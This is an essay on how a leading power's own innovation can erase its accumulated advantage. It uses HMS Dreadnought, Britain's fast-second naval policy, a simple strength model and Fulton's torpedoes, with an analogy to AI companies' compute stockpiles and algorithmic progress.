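# When a Leader's Own Breakthrough Erases Its Accumulated Advantage

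## What it means for a leader to erase its own lead

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns where others had four. It made every older battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Critics at the time and historians since have faulted Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, for cancelling Britain's advantage in the older ships. But Britain kept its lead. When war broke out in 1914, it had 29 battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind to Germany's 17, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

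A state or firm often leads because of what it has accumulated, and a new invention can make those holdings worth less. The invention usually comes from a rival, but Dreadnought is the standard example of a leader making it and lowering the value of its own holdings along with everyone else's. This effect now matters to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), because the leading ones own far more computer chips than their competitors and keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips.

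### Stock, flow and residual value

A *stock advantage* is a lead in assets already accumulated, such as ships in service or chips installed. A *flow advantage* is a lead in the rate at which a country or company can make, pay for or invent new ones. A navy with 30 battleships against a rival's 12 has a stock advantage, while one whose shipyards finish four battleships a year against a rival's three has a flow advantage. The two usually go together, since the money and shipyards that produced a large fleet are often still there, but a rich latecomer may own few ships and build quickly.

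*Residual value* is the share of its former usefulness that an old asset keeps after a new type appears, on a scale from 0 to 1. If five old battleships are worth one new one, the residual value of an old battleship is 0.2. The number is a judgement that depends on the job. An old battleship that could not survive a fleet action against dreadnoughts could still escort merchant ships or shell a coast, so its residual value would be much higher for those tasks.

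*Self-devaluation* happens when a leader's own innovation lowers the value of assets the leader already holds. The leader may not end up weaker against its rivals, because their old assets lose value too and the leader may be quicker to make the new kind. Dreadnought was a clear case of self-devaluation, but that doesn't establish whether it did Britain any significant harm.

### Four effects that look similar

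A leader can also fall behind because a rival makes the invention. The leader's old assets lose value in the same way, but the rival gets the head start in building new ones. Much of the research on industrial leadership is about this case. *The evolving boundary of green technology* (2025), a study of which countries lead in green invention, draws on Lee and Malerba's 2017 work on how a break in technology can let newcomers skip the established path and pass the incumbents.

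Commercial AI products age in this way too. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast a released version of an AI model loses market share as competitors improve. By its estimate, a version that stays the same while rivals keep pace with the best loses share at a rate that would leave it with about 6 percent of its original share after a year, even though it works as well as it did at release. Some of its customers may move to newer versions from the same developer, and that part of the loss is self-devaluation.

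Copying, by contrast, ends the leader's exclusive hold on something new without making its older possessions less useful. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) models this with two firms climbing a technology ladder, where the gap between them has a maximum size. If the leader is already at the maximum and takes another step, the laggard also moves up one step for free. One reason is that old patents expire and the leader stops caring who learns from them. As in the Dreadnought story, the leader's innovation helps its rival, but through leaked knowledge and not by devaluing what the leader owns. In real cases copying and devaluation often occur together, because a rival that cannot copy the new type gains little from the devaluation of the old one.

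Ordinary wear is easier to distinguish from self-devaluation. A hull rusts and an engine needs overhaul whether or not anyone invents anything. Self-devaluation is a form of obsolescence, in which the old ship steams as well as before but something better now exists.

Computer processors show the difference well. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study by Goettler and Gordon (2011) of the rivalry between Intel and AMD. Processors hardly wear out, so customers who already own a working one have little reason to buy another, and both firms have an incentive to innovate to make the old ones obsolete. A monopolist would have an even stronger incentive to do this, but it would not be competing to have the best chip, which also encourages innovation. The customers own the processors that lose value, and the innovator profits from the loss. The Royal Navy, by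 contrast, both ordered the new ship and owned the old ones.

Self-devaluation most closely resembles the handicap of an early start, which the American economist Thorstein Veblen described in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915) and which is now known as the "penalty of taking the lead". His example was the small coal wagons on British railways, the "silly little bobtailed carriages". Sidings, terminals and loading equipment were all built for small wagons, so an owner who bought bigger ones would gain little unless everyone else rebuilt as well. Germany built its system later and had less to work around. Economic historians have since disputed whether the small wagons were really inefficient, but the mechanism does not depend on that example. In 1937, the Dutch historian Jan Romein named a similar idea the "law of the handicap of a head start".

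In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the Harvard economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron looked at the same situation from the latecomer's side. He argued that a backward country develops differently from an advanced one, and often faster, because of its backwardness. One reason is that it can use techniques that others have already worked out. He wrote that industrialisation looked more promising the larger the backlog of inventions available to borrow. St John (2021), in *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*, gives growth rates that fit the claim: around 2 to 3 percent a year for British industry during the Industrial Revolution, around 6 percent for Germany, and 8 percent for Russia in the 1890s. St John still finds the model too loosely specified to be a convincing explanation. In 1986 the economist Moses Abramovitz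 added that a backward country has this potential for rapid growth only if its society can use the borrowed technology.

Both accounts differ from self-devaluation in how the leader behaves. Veblen's leader keeps using its old equipment because replacing it is unprofitable, and a latecomer overtakes it with newer equipment. Under self-devaluation, the leader moves to the new type first. Gerschenkron's backlog still matters afterwards, because it is one reason a rival may need less time to make the new type than the leader needed to invent it.

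### A model with thirty old ships

Simple arithmetic shows how much self-devaluation costs a leader. Measure everything in new-type ships, and count the strength of each side as:

strength = residual value × old stock + build rate × time

Here "time" means the years a side has spent building the new type. Suppose the leader has 30 old battleships and the rival has 12. (These are illustrative numbers, not the real fleets.) A new type appears, leaving each old ship with a residual value of 0.2. The leader builds 4 new ships a year from the start, and the rival builds 3 a year but starts one year late.

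When the new type appears, the leader's old fleet is worth 6 new ships and the rival's is worth 2.4. The ratio is 2.5, the same as before, because both fleets lost the same proportion of their value. After one year the leader has the equivalent of 10 new ships and the rival still has 2.4, so the ratio rises to about 4.2. Then the rival's yards start delivering, and the ratio drops to 2.1 after three years and 1.6 after eight. As the old ships make up less of each fleet's value, the ratio approaches the ratio of the build rates, which is 4 divided by 3, or about 1.33.

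A lead can be measured as a ratio, as a margin, or in time. The margin is the leader's strength minus the rival's. The lead in time is the number of years the rival would need to reach the leader's current strength. The table gives all three, alongside the figures for a world with no new type, in which both sides keep building old ships at the same rates and the rival has no delay.

| Years | Ratio, new type | Margin, new type | Lead in time, new type | Ratio, no new type | Margin, no new type | Lead in time, no new type |
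|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 years | 2.5 | 18 | 6 years |
| 1 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 2.5 years | 2.3 | 19 | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 3.2 years | 2.0 | 21 | 7 years |
| 8 | 1.6 | 14.6 | 4.9 years | 1.7 | 26 | 8.7 years |

Judged by ratios alone, the innovation seems to help the leader for about four years and then hurt it slightly. In this model, the ratio ends at 1.33 with or without the new type, so the new type changes only the path to that value.

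By the other two measures, the leader is worse off from the first day. The margins in the new-type columns are in new ships, and those on the right are in old ones. At year zero the 3.6 and the 18 describe the same gap, since 18 old ships are worth 3.6 new ones, but the gap now takes less work to close. Before the new type, the rival needed six years of building to reach the leader's strength. Afterwards it needs 1.2 years of building, plus the year it has to wait before starting. The lead in time recovers slowly as the leader outbuilds the rival, but after eight years it is still well short of the original six.

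Which measure matters depends on what the lead is for. If the two fleets will meet in one battle, the ratio is a reasonable guide. A country that has to send ships to other seas needs a margin, so that enough are left at home. Time matters most to a leader that wants to do something before others catch up, and people usually describe leads in AI in months.

The comparison with a world of no new type can also mislead, because the leader may not be able to prevent the new type. 1914-1918-online notes that the Admiralty had learned of American, Italian and Japanese plans for battleships with only big guns. Suppose the rival in the example builds the new type first and the leader starts a year late. After one year the leader has 6 and the rival has 5.4, a ratio of 1.1 where it would otherwise have been 4.2. If the leader started 1.2 years late, the rival would draw level.

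### When the loss lasts

By the same arithmetic, a lasting loss requires three conditions. If any one of them fails, the leader either loses little or soon wins back what it lost.

For a leader to erase its own lead, the old stock must lose most of its value. In the example, the new type destroys 80 percent of the value of the leader's 18 extra ships, or 14.4 ships' worth. The leader's head start offsets 3 ships of that loss, because the rival loses a year in which it would have built them. The net loss is 11.4 ships, the difference between the two margin columns in every row from year one on. With a residual value of 0.8, the leader would lose only 3.6 ships' worth, for a net loss of 0.6. At 0.9, it would have a small net gain.

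Rivals must also be able to make the new type soon. In the example, the leader's head start would make up its whole loss only if the rival started 4.8 years late instead of one. How soon a rival can start depends on copying, borrowed technology, and industrial capacity. A rival that fully understands the new design will still be late if it has no yard large enough to build it.

The last condition is that the leader has little flow advantage. If the leader builds 8 new ships a year instead of 4, it wins back its old margin of 18 in a little over two years rather than more than eleven. Its ratio to the rival's fleet would tend to 2.67, higher than the 2.5 it started with, so devaluing the old fleets would improve its relative position. If the original build rates are reversed, so that the leader builds 3 a year and the rival 4, the rival would overtake the leader after 18 years even without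 the new type, but the new type cuts that to 7.6. A leader that can no longer outbuild its rivals depends on its existing stock, so it has the most to lose from making that stock obsolete.

The 29 British and 17 German ships in the 1914 figures were all of the new kind, so the totals show how fast each country had built since 1906. They show very little about the older fleets that worried Fisher's critics.

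The model assumes that a new ship takes no more money or yard time than an old one and that build rates stay constant, although a rival that sees a chance to catch up may well spend more. Either assumption could change the result if it is wrong. If new ships cost twice as much as old ones, both sides build half as many, and the old fleets matter for longer.

### The vocabulary of AI

An AI *model* is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In *training*, a computer passes huge quantities of examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts those numbers. *Running* a model, also called inference, means using the finished numbers to answer requests. Both take *compute*, or computing power. An actor's *compute stockpile* is the chips it owns or controls.

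AI companies need compute for research experiments and for generating artificial training data. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that OpenAI was spending nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. It puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI.

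In the ship example's terms, installed chips are a stock advantage, and the money, supplier contracts, electricity and research staff that bring in more chips and better methods are a flow advantage. American export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment mainly affect the flow by making it harder for Chinese companies to add to what they have.

Two kinds of progress reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard. Better hardware gives more arithmetic per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods, which reach the same capability with less compute. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach 93 percent accuracy on a standard image-recognition test halved every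 nine months because of better methods.

A new generation of chips makes a stockpile of installed chips more outdated, much as a new type of ship makes an existing fleet more outdated, though the company that designs the new chips is often not the one that owns the old ones. A better algorithm usually runs on the old chips too, so its effect on their value is much less obvious.

A *frontier AI company*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models that are among the most capable in existence. Pilz and colleagues point out that the companies with the most compute also tend to employ many talented researchers, so they may make algorithmic advances that others lack. The company that owns a large stockpile of compute is therefore often the one whose discoveries could change how much that compute is worth.

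## British battleships, from a policy of waiting to HMS Dreadnought

For most of the nineteenth century Britain had the largest navy in the world and tried not to be the first to change the design of warships. Instead, it followed a *fast-second policy*, in which it waited for another country to produce something better, then copied it and built more of it. HMS Dreadnought departed from this policy, and much of the argument about the ship is over whether Britain should have kept waiting.

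### Letting others go first

Britain's policy of waiting depended on its shipyards. According to *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010), British-built or British-owned ships accounted for 80 to 90 percent of ocean trade by the late nineteenth century. An industry of that size could build complex warships faster and more cheaply than any other country's. So the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, ordered ships in batches and kept the designs conservative. If a foreign navy introduced a good idea, British yards could have their own version at sea before the country that had thought of it. Ross adds that this worked only if the navy judged the new idea's merits in time.

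France, Britain's usual rival, had the opposite interest. In 1822 the French artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans argued that Britain would keep its advantage as long as numbers decided the balance at sea. According to Breemer's *The Great Race* (2011), he proposed small steam vessels with metal armour and a few large guns firing explosive shells, able to destroy the biggest wooden battleship. Paixhans expected Britain to copy the idea, but he thought France would still gain because the new ships would need fewer experienced sailors, and Britain had far more of those.

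France put shell guns throughout its fleet in 1837, and Britain adopted them in 1839. In 1850 France launched Napoléon, the first battleship designed from the start to run mainly on steam, and Britain hurried to finish its own. Breemer quotes a description of the British rule as "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate".

Iron armour put the policy under more strain. In March 1858 France ordered the first three ships of a new type, led by Gloire, with wooden hulls, steam engines and about four and a half inches of iron plating. A British officer, Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, had watched French gunners fire at similar plates from 20 metres. Hollow shot broke into dust, and even cast-steel shot split the plates but did not go through them.

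Sir Baldwin Walker, who as Surveyor of the Navy was responsible for the design of British warships, at first thought the French ships would be unstable in heavy seas and that better guns would soon defeat their armour. He then changed his mind and set out the policy in a statement that historians still quote. Britain, "possessing as she does so large a navy", had no interest in any change that would require a new class of costly ships until foreign powers built ships that its existing ones could not face. A reply then became a matter of "absolute necessity". France was now building fast armoured frigates, so he argued that Britain had to do the same without delay. Parliament never saw this reasoning in full. When Sir Charles Napier, an MP, asked in March 1859 for Walker's 1858 letters to the Admiralty, the minister refused, saying they were confidential, according to Hansard, the record of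 parliamentary debates.

The Admiralty ordered HMS Warrior in May 1859, and the ship entered service in the summer of 1861. At more than 9,000 tons, Warrior was nearly twice the size of Gloire and more heavily armed, and its hull was entirely iron. France planned ten more ironclads and nine floating batteries in 1860, but the programme soon slowed. Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, dates the effective end of the race to December 1861, when Napoleon III's government stopped raising extra money without consulting the legislature. The ironclads planned in 1860 entered service only between 1865 and 1867.

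Breemer quotes the Admiralty's political head, Sir John Pakington, as "mortified and vexed" at the lost ground, but Lambert thinks Britain let the French go first on purpose, knowing that it could outbuild them. He points out that British designers had drawn up a wooden-hulled ironclad by March 1858. The dates fit Lambert's account better, since Britain waited fourteen months after the first French order before ordering Warrior, and the next Admiralty board still ordered three more wooden battleships while it waited to see how Warrior performed.

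The new type also favoured Britain's industrial strengths. In 1858 France held 133,000 loads of ship timber to Britain's 70,000, but Britain made more than four times as much pig iron. Using iron for hulls as well as armour reduced the value of France's timber stockpile and increased that of Britain's ironworks. The wooden battleships still kept much of their value for several years. Lambert notes that the first ironclads were of doubtful seaworthiness, so Britain needed its wooden ships to command the open ocean while it countered the French ironclads near home.

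The policy relied on good intelligence, which was not always available. In May 1861 a speaker recorded in Hansard recalled that the Admiralty's spokesman had told the Commons, on the best information he had, that France had six armoured frigates built or under construction. By then France had ordered ten more.

Waiting for others to go first could also leave Britain behind. After accidents with guns loaded from the rear, the Royal Navy returned in 1865 to guns loaded from the muzzle. It kept them for about 15 years while French and German makers improved rear-loading guns, which were clearly better by the mid-1870s. Britain was also years behind France in building with steel. Breemer's reasons include the uneven quality of British steel and, in some historians' view, British manufacturers' investment in ironworks. Britain fought no major naval power in those years, so it is hard to know how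 much the delay mattered.

### What was new in 1906

Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's top post, in October 1904, with orders to save money. Within three months he had a committee working on a new battleship. A typical battleship of the time had four large guns and various smaller ones, and its piston engines drove it at 15 to 18 knots. The new ship could fire eight of its ten 12-inch guns to one side and had no guns of intermediate size. Using one size of heavy gun made aiming easier at long range, because gunners corrected their fire by watching where shells splashed and could not easily tell the splashes of different-sized shells apart.

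Steam turbines were the other large change. They were lighter than piston engines and could drive the ship at nearly 21 knots continuously, whereas piston engines risked breaking down if run at full speed for long. Dreadnought was 2.5 to 3 knots faster than existing battleships and slightly cheaper to maintain than the preceding Lord Nelson class, according to History of War's *HMS Dreadnought*. It cost about £1.8 million to build, less than 10% more than a Lord Nelson.

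Portsmouth Dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel in October 1905, launched the hull in February 1906 and finished the ship by December. It worked that quickly partly because it used guns and turrets already made for other ships. The first American all-big-gun battleships, South Carolina and Michigan, took from December 1906 to early 1910 to build, according to 1914-1918-online.

Of the two changes, the turbines may have done more harm to the older fleet. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* points out that South Carolina had roughly the hull of an older American battleship with the guns rearranged. It could lead a squadron of older ships, and eventually did. A 21-knot battleship could do that only by slowing down to match them. If the new type had arrived in its American form, the old ships would have been weaker but still useful beside the new ones.

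### How many battleships each navy had

Popular figures for the old fleets differ because some include second- and third-class ships, some include ships still in the yards, and some exclude ships above a certain age. Chest of Books' *Relative Strength In Materiel Principal Navies* reproduces a list for the end of 1903 that separates the classes. Hansard (1905) gives the battleships laid down between 1900 and 1904, and Hansard (1906) gives those under construction in May 1906. Hansard's *Battleships British and German*, a parliamentary answer from 1912, covers earlier completions.

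| What the figure counts | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-class battleships, end of 1903 | 49 | 20 | 14 |
| Battleships laid down, 1900–1904 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Battleships completed, 1899–1905 | 27 | – | 14 |
| Battleships under construction, May 1906 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Russia, Italy and the United States each had 12 first-class battleships at the end of 1903, and Japan had 6. Britain's official yardstick was the "two-power standard" of 1889, a fleet at least equal to any two others together. Britain easily met this standard in first-class ships, with 49 against 34 for France and Germany together. But across all classes, including ships still being built, Britain had 65 battleships in May 1904, while France and Germany together had 74, according to Hansard (1904).

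In Hansard (1906), the MP Carlyon Bellairs complained that an official return listed five ships as first-class battleships although the Admiralty had written them off the previous November, calling them three-quarters worn out and vulnerable to second-class cruisers. Some of Britain's lead in old ships therefore existed only on paper, so a new invention could not erase it.

Britain's advantage in building was more solid. According to Hansard's *Naval Construction*, Britain completed 348,385 tons of battleships for £25.5 million in the six years to March 1906, while Germany completed 143,122 tons for £13.2 million. That is about £73 a ton in Britain and £92 in Germany. French ships also cost about £92 a ton, American ships £87 and Russian ships £86. British yards were producing nearly two and a half times Germany's tonnage at a fifth less per ton, which supports what Ross says of them.

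But Britain's lead was already shrinking before Fisher took office. Between 1900 and 1904 Britain laid down 13 battleships to Germany's 10, a ratio of 1.3 to 1, while its existing first-class ships outnumbered Germany's by 3.5 to 1.

### The race with Germany

Germany had also committed to a large fleet before Dreadnought was afloat. On 30 November 1905 it had six battleships under construction and a law that provided for 18 more by 1917 (Hansard, 1906, written answer). By 1910, after amendments in 1906 and 1908, the target for 1920 was 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers, all less than 20 years old (Hansard, 1910).

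Dreadnought interrupted this programme. German designers had not considered more than four 11-inch guns until news of the British ship reached them, and the navy started no new battleship between the autumn of 1905 and the summer of 1907. The Kiel Canal, which let German warships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without going round Denmark, was also too small for the bigger new ships. Germany began to widen it in 1907 and did not finish until June 1914.

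The table adds up the new battleships that the History Learning Site lists for each year, apparently by launch date. It leaves out battlecruisers, which had battleship guns but thinner armour and higher speed.

| End of year | British dreadnought battleships launched | German | British margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1908 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1909 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 1910 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
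| 1911 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 1912 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 1913 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| 1914 | 29 | 17 | 12 |

By 1909 Britain's margin in battleships was down to one. In March, during that year's "naval scare", the government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912, after reports that German yards were gathering materials ahead of schedule. The government had planned to order four ships, and four more if necessary, but after a loud press campaign it ordered all eight. The forecast was too high, as Germany had 11 dreadnoughts in July 1912, counting battlecruisers and one ship still on trials.

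Counting launches also makes Britain's position in 1909 look worse than it was, because a launched ship still needed a year or more of work. At the end of 1909 Britain had five dreadnought battleships and three battlecruisers in service, while Germany had two battleships. The danger was what German yards could build next, and Britain responded by ordering more ships. The model with thirty old ships kept build rates fixed, but Britain raised its rate when the gap narrowed.

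That helped raise the navy's annual budget from about £32 million in 1908 to more than £51 million in 1914, although Fisher had come in to cut it.

Three common figures for 1914 are consistent but count different ships. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts 20 British and 13 German dreadnought battleships completed by the outbreak of war. Adding nine British and four German battlecruisers gives the 29 to 17 in 1914-1918-online. The table above also has 29 and 17, but this is a coincidence, because it includes unfinished battleships and excludes battlecruisers. At the Battle of Jutland in May 1916, the only major battle between the two fleets, Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships and Germany 16, or 37 and 21 with battlecruisers.

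The older battleships were still useful. Germany took a squadron of them to Jutland, where British destroyers torpedoed one, Pommern, which sank with everyone aboard. Britain used its own to guard the Channel and joined France in sending old battleships against the Turkish forts at the Dardanelles in March 1915. The British and French lost three in one day there, but could bear the loss because the main fleet did not depend on them. Dreadnought itself aged quickly, and by July 1916 it was on coastal defence duty in the Channel.

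### The three conditions for a lasting loss

Britain met the first condition, a collapse in the value of the old stock, only for fleet battles. A pre-dreadnought had half as many heavy guns on a broadside as HMS Dreadnought and could not keep up with her. The old ships kept far more of their value for bombardment and patrol, and Britain, with sea routes all over the world, had more of that work than Germany.

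Britain would have lost part of its old lead as its ships aged, even if Fisher had built nothing new. The German fleet laws treated a battleship as due for replacement after 20 years, and by that rule a British ship launched in 1892 would have dropped out of the count by 1912.

The second condition, that rivals can soon make the new type, was met after a delay. Germany finished its first dreadnought in October 1909, nearly three years after Britain. That was a long head start by the standards of the time, though part of the delay came from redesigning ships rather than from failing to understand the new one. Britain had little to keep secret, because anyone could see that the ship had ten big guns, and passenger ships already used turbines.

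The third condition, a weak flow advantage, did not hold for Britain. It had more and cheaper shipyards, and an alarmed Parliament funded eight ships in one year. Britain also improved its position without building ships, by settling its main colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and, under Fisher, bringing ships home from distant stations. The number of British battleships in home waters rose from 16 at the start of 1904 to 25 by the end of 1905, before Dreadnought was launched.

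### The argument over whether Britain needed the ship

Critics at the time made the fast-second argument almost exactly as Walker had made it. David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told a peace meeting in London in July 1908 that Britain had started the new competition itself. He said Britain had held an overwhelming lead and did not need dreadnoughts, and that if another country had begun to build them, Britain could have built them faster. Sir Frederick Richards, a former First Sea Lord, complained that the new policy had in effect scrapped the whole British fleet when it was practically equal to all the other navies combined.

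Richards was exaggerating. Britain had 49 first-class battleships at the end of 1903, and the other six large navies had 76. Figures for all warships in Hansard (1906) also show Britain behind, with about 2.0 million tons against 2.7 million for France, Germany, Russia and Italy, although Bellairs called such tonnage comparisons "most misleading". But Richards was right that Britain's position was strong. Japan had just destroyed most of Russia's battle fleet at Tsushima in May 1905, and Russia had been one of the two powers Britain measured itself against.

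Other critics objected to the design. Admiral Sir Reginald Custance, a former director of naval intelligence, attacked it in *Blackwood's Magazine* under the name "Barfleur". Lord Brassey's *Naval Annual* had already argued in 1905 that three medium battleships cost the same as two large ones and carried more guns between them. If these critics were right, the older ships kept more of their value than Fisher supposed. But the other leading navies disagreed, and all of them built dreadnoughts.

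Fisher's defenders replied that the type would have appeared whatever Britain did. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American officer, Homer Poundstone, proposed a battleship with twelve 11-inch guns. Japan laid down Satsuma five months before Dreadnought and planned to give it twelve 12-inch guns, but a shortage of guns left it with four. Arthur Marder, whose five volumes on the period (1961–70) were long the standard account, saw Dreadnought as an answer to the growing German navy, and as a ship that Britain's yards could build more quickly and cheaply than anyone else's.

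The historian John Brooks rejected that defence in a 2007 article, *Dreadnought: Blunder or Stroke of Genius?* As Ross summarises the argument in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Britain should have made one more modest improvement to the old type and relied on its shipyards to answer any foreign innovation, which would have delayed the next round of the naval race. Brooks accepts that ships like Dreadnought may have been inevitable, but disputes the timing. Fisher had acted on inaccurate intelligence. Early in 1905 only the United States was working toward a battleship with a single size of big gun, and only slowly, while Germany was not considering one.

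Brooks is persuasive about 1905. A published design does not show that anyone was building the ship, and the record of who was building what favours Brooks over Marder. Ross objects that Brooks starts in the wrong place by hardly mentioning the battlecruisers. The Admiralty ordered the first of them, the Invincible class, in the same year's programme as Dreadnought. They were faster than Dreadnought and had guns of the same size, so another pair of slow Lord Nelsons would have looked just as outdated beside them. Brooks's alternative therefore works only if Britain had held back the battlecruisers too.

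Ross is one of several historians who think that Dreadnought was never the goal of Fisher's programme. Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that Britain could no longer afford to build every kind of ship its commitments required, and that Fisher was looking for a cheaper way to keep the country supreme at sea. Charles Fairbanks (1991) thought that Dreadnought was a by-product of Fisher's plans for the battlecruiser. Nicholas Lambert (1999) argued that Fisher also planned to use submarines and torpedo craft to make the waters around Britain too dangerous for an invasion fleet, while fast battlecruisers protected the empire and its trade.

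Fisher's words and the orders he placed support this view. In May 1904 he asked "what is the use of Battleships as we have hitherto known them?" and answered "NONE!" The 1905–06 naval programme had one battleship and four armoured cruisers, though the Admiralty later dropped one of the cruisers. Ross suggests that the battleship was partly there to prove the turbine to people who judged naval power by battleships. It may also have been the ship Fisher could hurry most easily, because a naval dockyard built it, while a private firm had designed the cruisers. But the battleship was at sea long before anyone could judge the cruisers, so the navy ordered more battleships in the meantime. Fisher was also inconsistent, since the paper in which he dismissed battleships listed a 21-knot battleship among the four types the navy needed.

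Seligmann's *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* rejects much of this account. Seligmann argues that if Fisher had meant to leave home defence to submarines and destroyers, he would have moved the battleships away from the North Sea. Instead Fisher created a new Home Fleet, mainly of the newest battleships, and based it at the Nore, on the North Sea coast. His war plans used the best destroyers to watch the German coast and warn of a German sortie, so that the battleships could come out and fight. Nicholas Lambert calls the 1907 plans a smokescreen, but Seligmann objects to accepting documents as genuine when they fit the theory and dismissing them as propaganda when they do not.

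Only about 2 percent of the Admiralty's registered files survive, which complicates the matter. But the registers that listed them also survive, and Seligmann argues that anyone who claims a cover-up should be able to name the missing files. Seligmann's account of what the navy did is the more convincing one. The programme of 1905–06 is still good evidence that Fisher preferred battlecruisers at the start. These conclusions are compatible, because Fisher did not necessarily get the fleet he wanted. If he did hope to replace the battleship, he was willing to write off far more of Britain's existing fleet than Dreadnought made obsolete, and he expected to gain by it.

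According to Ferreiro's review of *The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age*, a 2011 essay collection, the historian Michael Epkenhans describes how Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the builder of the German fleet, first saw Dreadnought as a "golden opportunity". Both navies would start from "point zero", and Germany could hope for parity. He came to regret his decision to compete as Britain outspent and outbuilt him. T. G. Otte, in the same collection, treats the ship as a failed attempt to deter Germany from building up its fleet. Tirpitz's first view is what one would expect from a rival who looked only at the stock of old ships. He misjudged how fast Britain could build new ones.

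### How much of the lead Britain lost

The parliamentary figures allow a rough measurement. Britain completed 27 battleships between 1899 and 1905 and Germany 14. Britain then finished five more of the old type and Germany six, for totals of 32 and 20. The table assumes that each of these was worth a fifth of a dreadnought and adds the dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service. The columns on the right show the position if nobody had invented the new type and each country had completed an old-type ship in place of each new one.

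| Date | Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, Britain / Germany | Ratio of total strength | Margin, in new ships | Ratio, no new type | Margin, no new type, in old ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1909 | 8 / 2 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
| July 1912 | 18 / 11 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 19 |
| August 1914 | 29 / 17 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 24 |

Measured by ratio, Britain lost nothing by introducing the new type. Its ratio in 1909 was better than it would have been otherwise, because its head start was then at its greatest, and by 1912 the ratio was the same as it would have been anyway. Giving the old ships a higher value brings the ratios closer together but doesn't reverse the result.

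Between the end of 1909 and August 1914 Germany completed a little over three of the new ships a year. At that rate, the British margin of 1912 equalled about three years of German building. It would have equalled nearly six if there had been no new type. By the outbreak of war the margin was a little over four years, and would have been a little over seven without the new type. Dreadnought therefore reduced Britain's lead, measured in the years Germany would have needed to catch up, by something like half in 1912 and about two-fifths in 1914.

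Those losses are measured against a world in which nobody built the new type, which was not possible. Brooks and Lloyd George were comparing Britain's decision with waiting and then copying. The American ships entered service in early 1910, so by waiting Britain might have kept the full value of its old fleet for about three more years. It would also have avoided some spending, though Germany had already committed to 24 battleships and Britain would have needed to respond to those anyway.

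Waiting would also have lost Britain its head start. Its margin in launched battleships was narrowest three years after Dreadnought appeared. If the same sequence had begun in 1910, the narrowest point would have fallen around 1913, on the eve of the war. British yards might have shortened the sequence, as they had after Gloire, but Germany would by then have had larger yards than in 1906 and a nearly finished canal. The case for waiting was strong given what the Admiralty could have known in 1905. An early start looks safer in light of the war in 1914, which Fisher could not have foreseen.

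## Other weapons that threatened their inventor's lead

A century before Dreadnought, Britain had the chance to sponsor a weapon for sinking the kind of ship it owned most of. The United States faced a similar choice about the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and again around 1970 about missiles with several warheads. Each time, critics warned that the country in the lead had the most to lose.

### Fulton's offer to Britain

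The American engineer Robert Fulton built a submarine, the Nautilus, in France in 1800 and tried to use it against British ships off the French coast. He never caught one, and Napoleon's government lost interest. In 1804 British agents persuaded him to come to London. He brought plans for a submarine and for what he called torpedoes, explosive charges that drifted against a ship's hull and were more like modern mines than modern torpedoes.

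Britain had over a hundred ships of the line, the large sailing warships that fought fleet battles, more than France and Spain combined. But these ships could do little about the invasion craft Napoleon was gathering in shallow water at Boulogne, protected by shore guns. The prime minister, William Pitt, wanted something that could reach them. A committee of experts rejected Fulton's submarine as impractical, but in July 1804 the government hired him at £200 a month to make torpedoes. A raid on Boulogne that October did almost no damage. On 15 October 1805, in a demonstration off the Kent coast, Fulton blew apart an anchored brig, the Dorothea.

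Fulton reported that Earl St Vincent, an admiral who had been the navy's political head until May 1804, said Pitt was a fool to encourage "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want", and which would deprive them of that command if it succeeded. Writers often repeat this as the Admiralty's verdict on the submarine, but by Fulton's account St Vincent was responding to the torpedo and the Dorothea trial. Fulton published the conversation in *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*, a pamphlet of 1810, when he was trying to sell the same weapons to the American government and a British admiral's alarm could help him do so. St Vincent was also a political opponent of Pitt. The objection is plausible, but Fulton is the only source for its wording.

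St Vincent's worry went further than Walker's in 1858, because a fast-second policy would not have answered it. Mines and submarines can stop others from using the sea without making it safe for anyone, so having the most of them does not give a navy control of it. If Fulton's weapons had worked, Britain's shipyards could not have restored its lead by building more of them.

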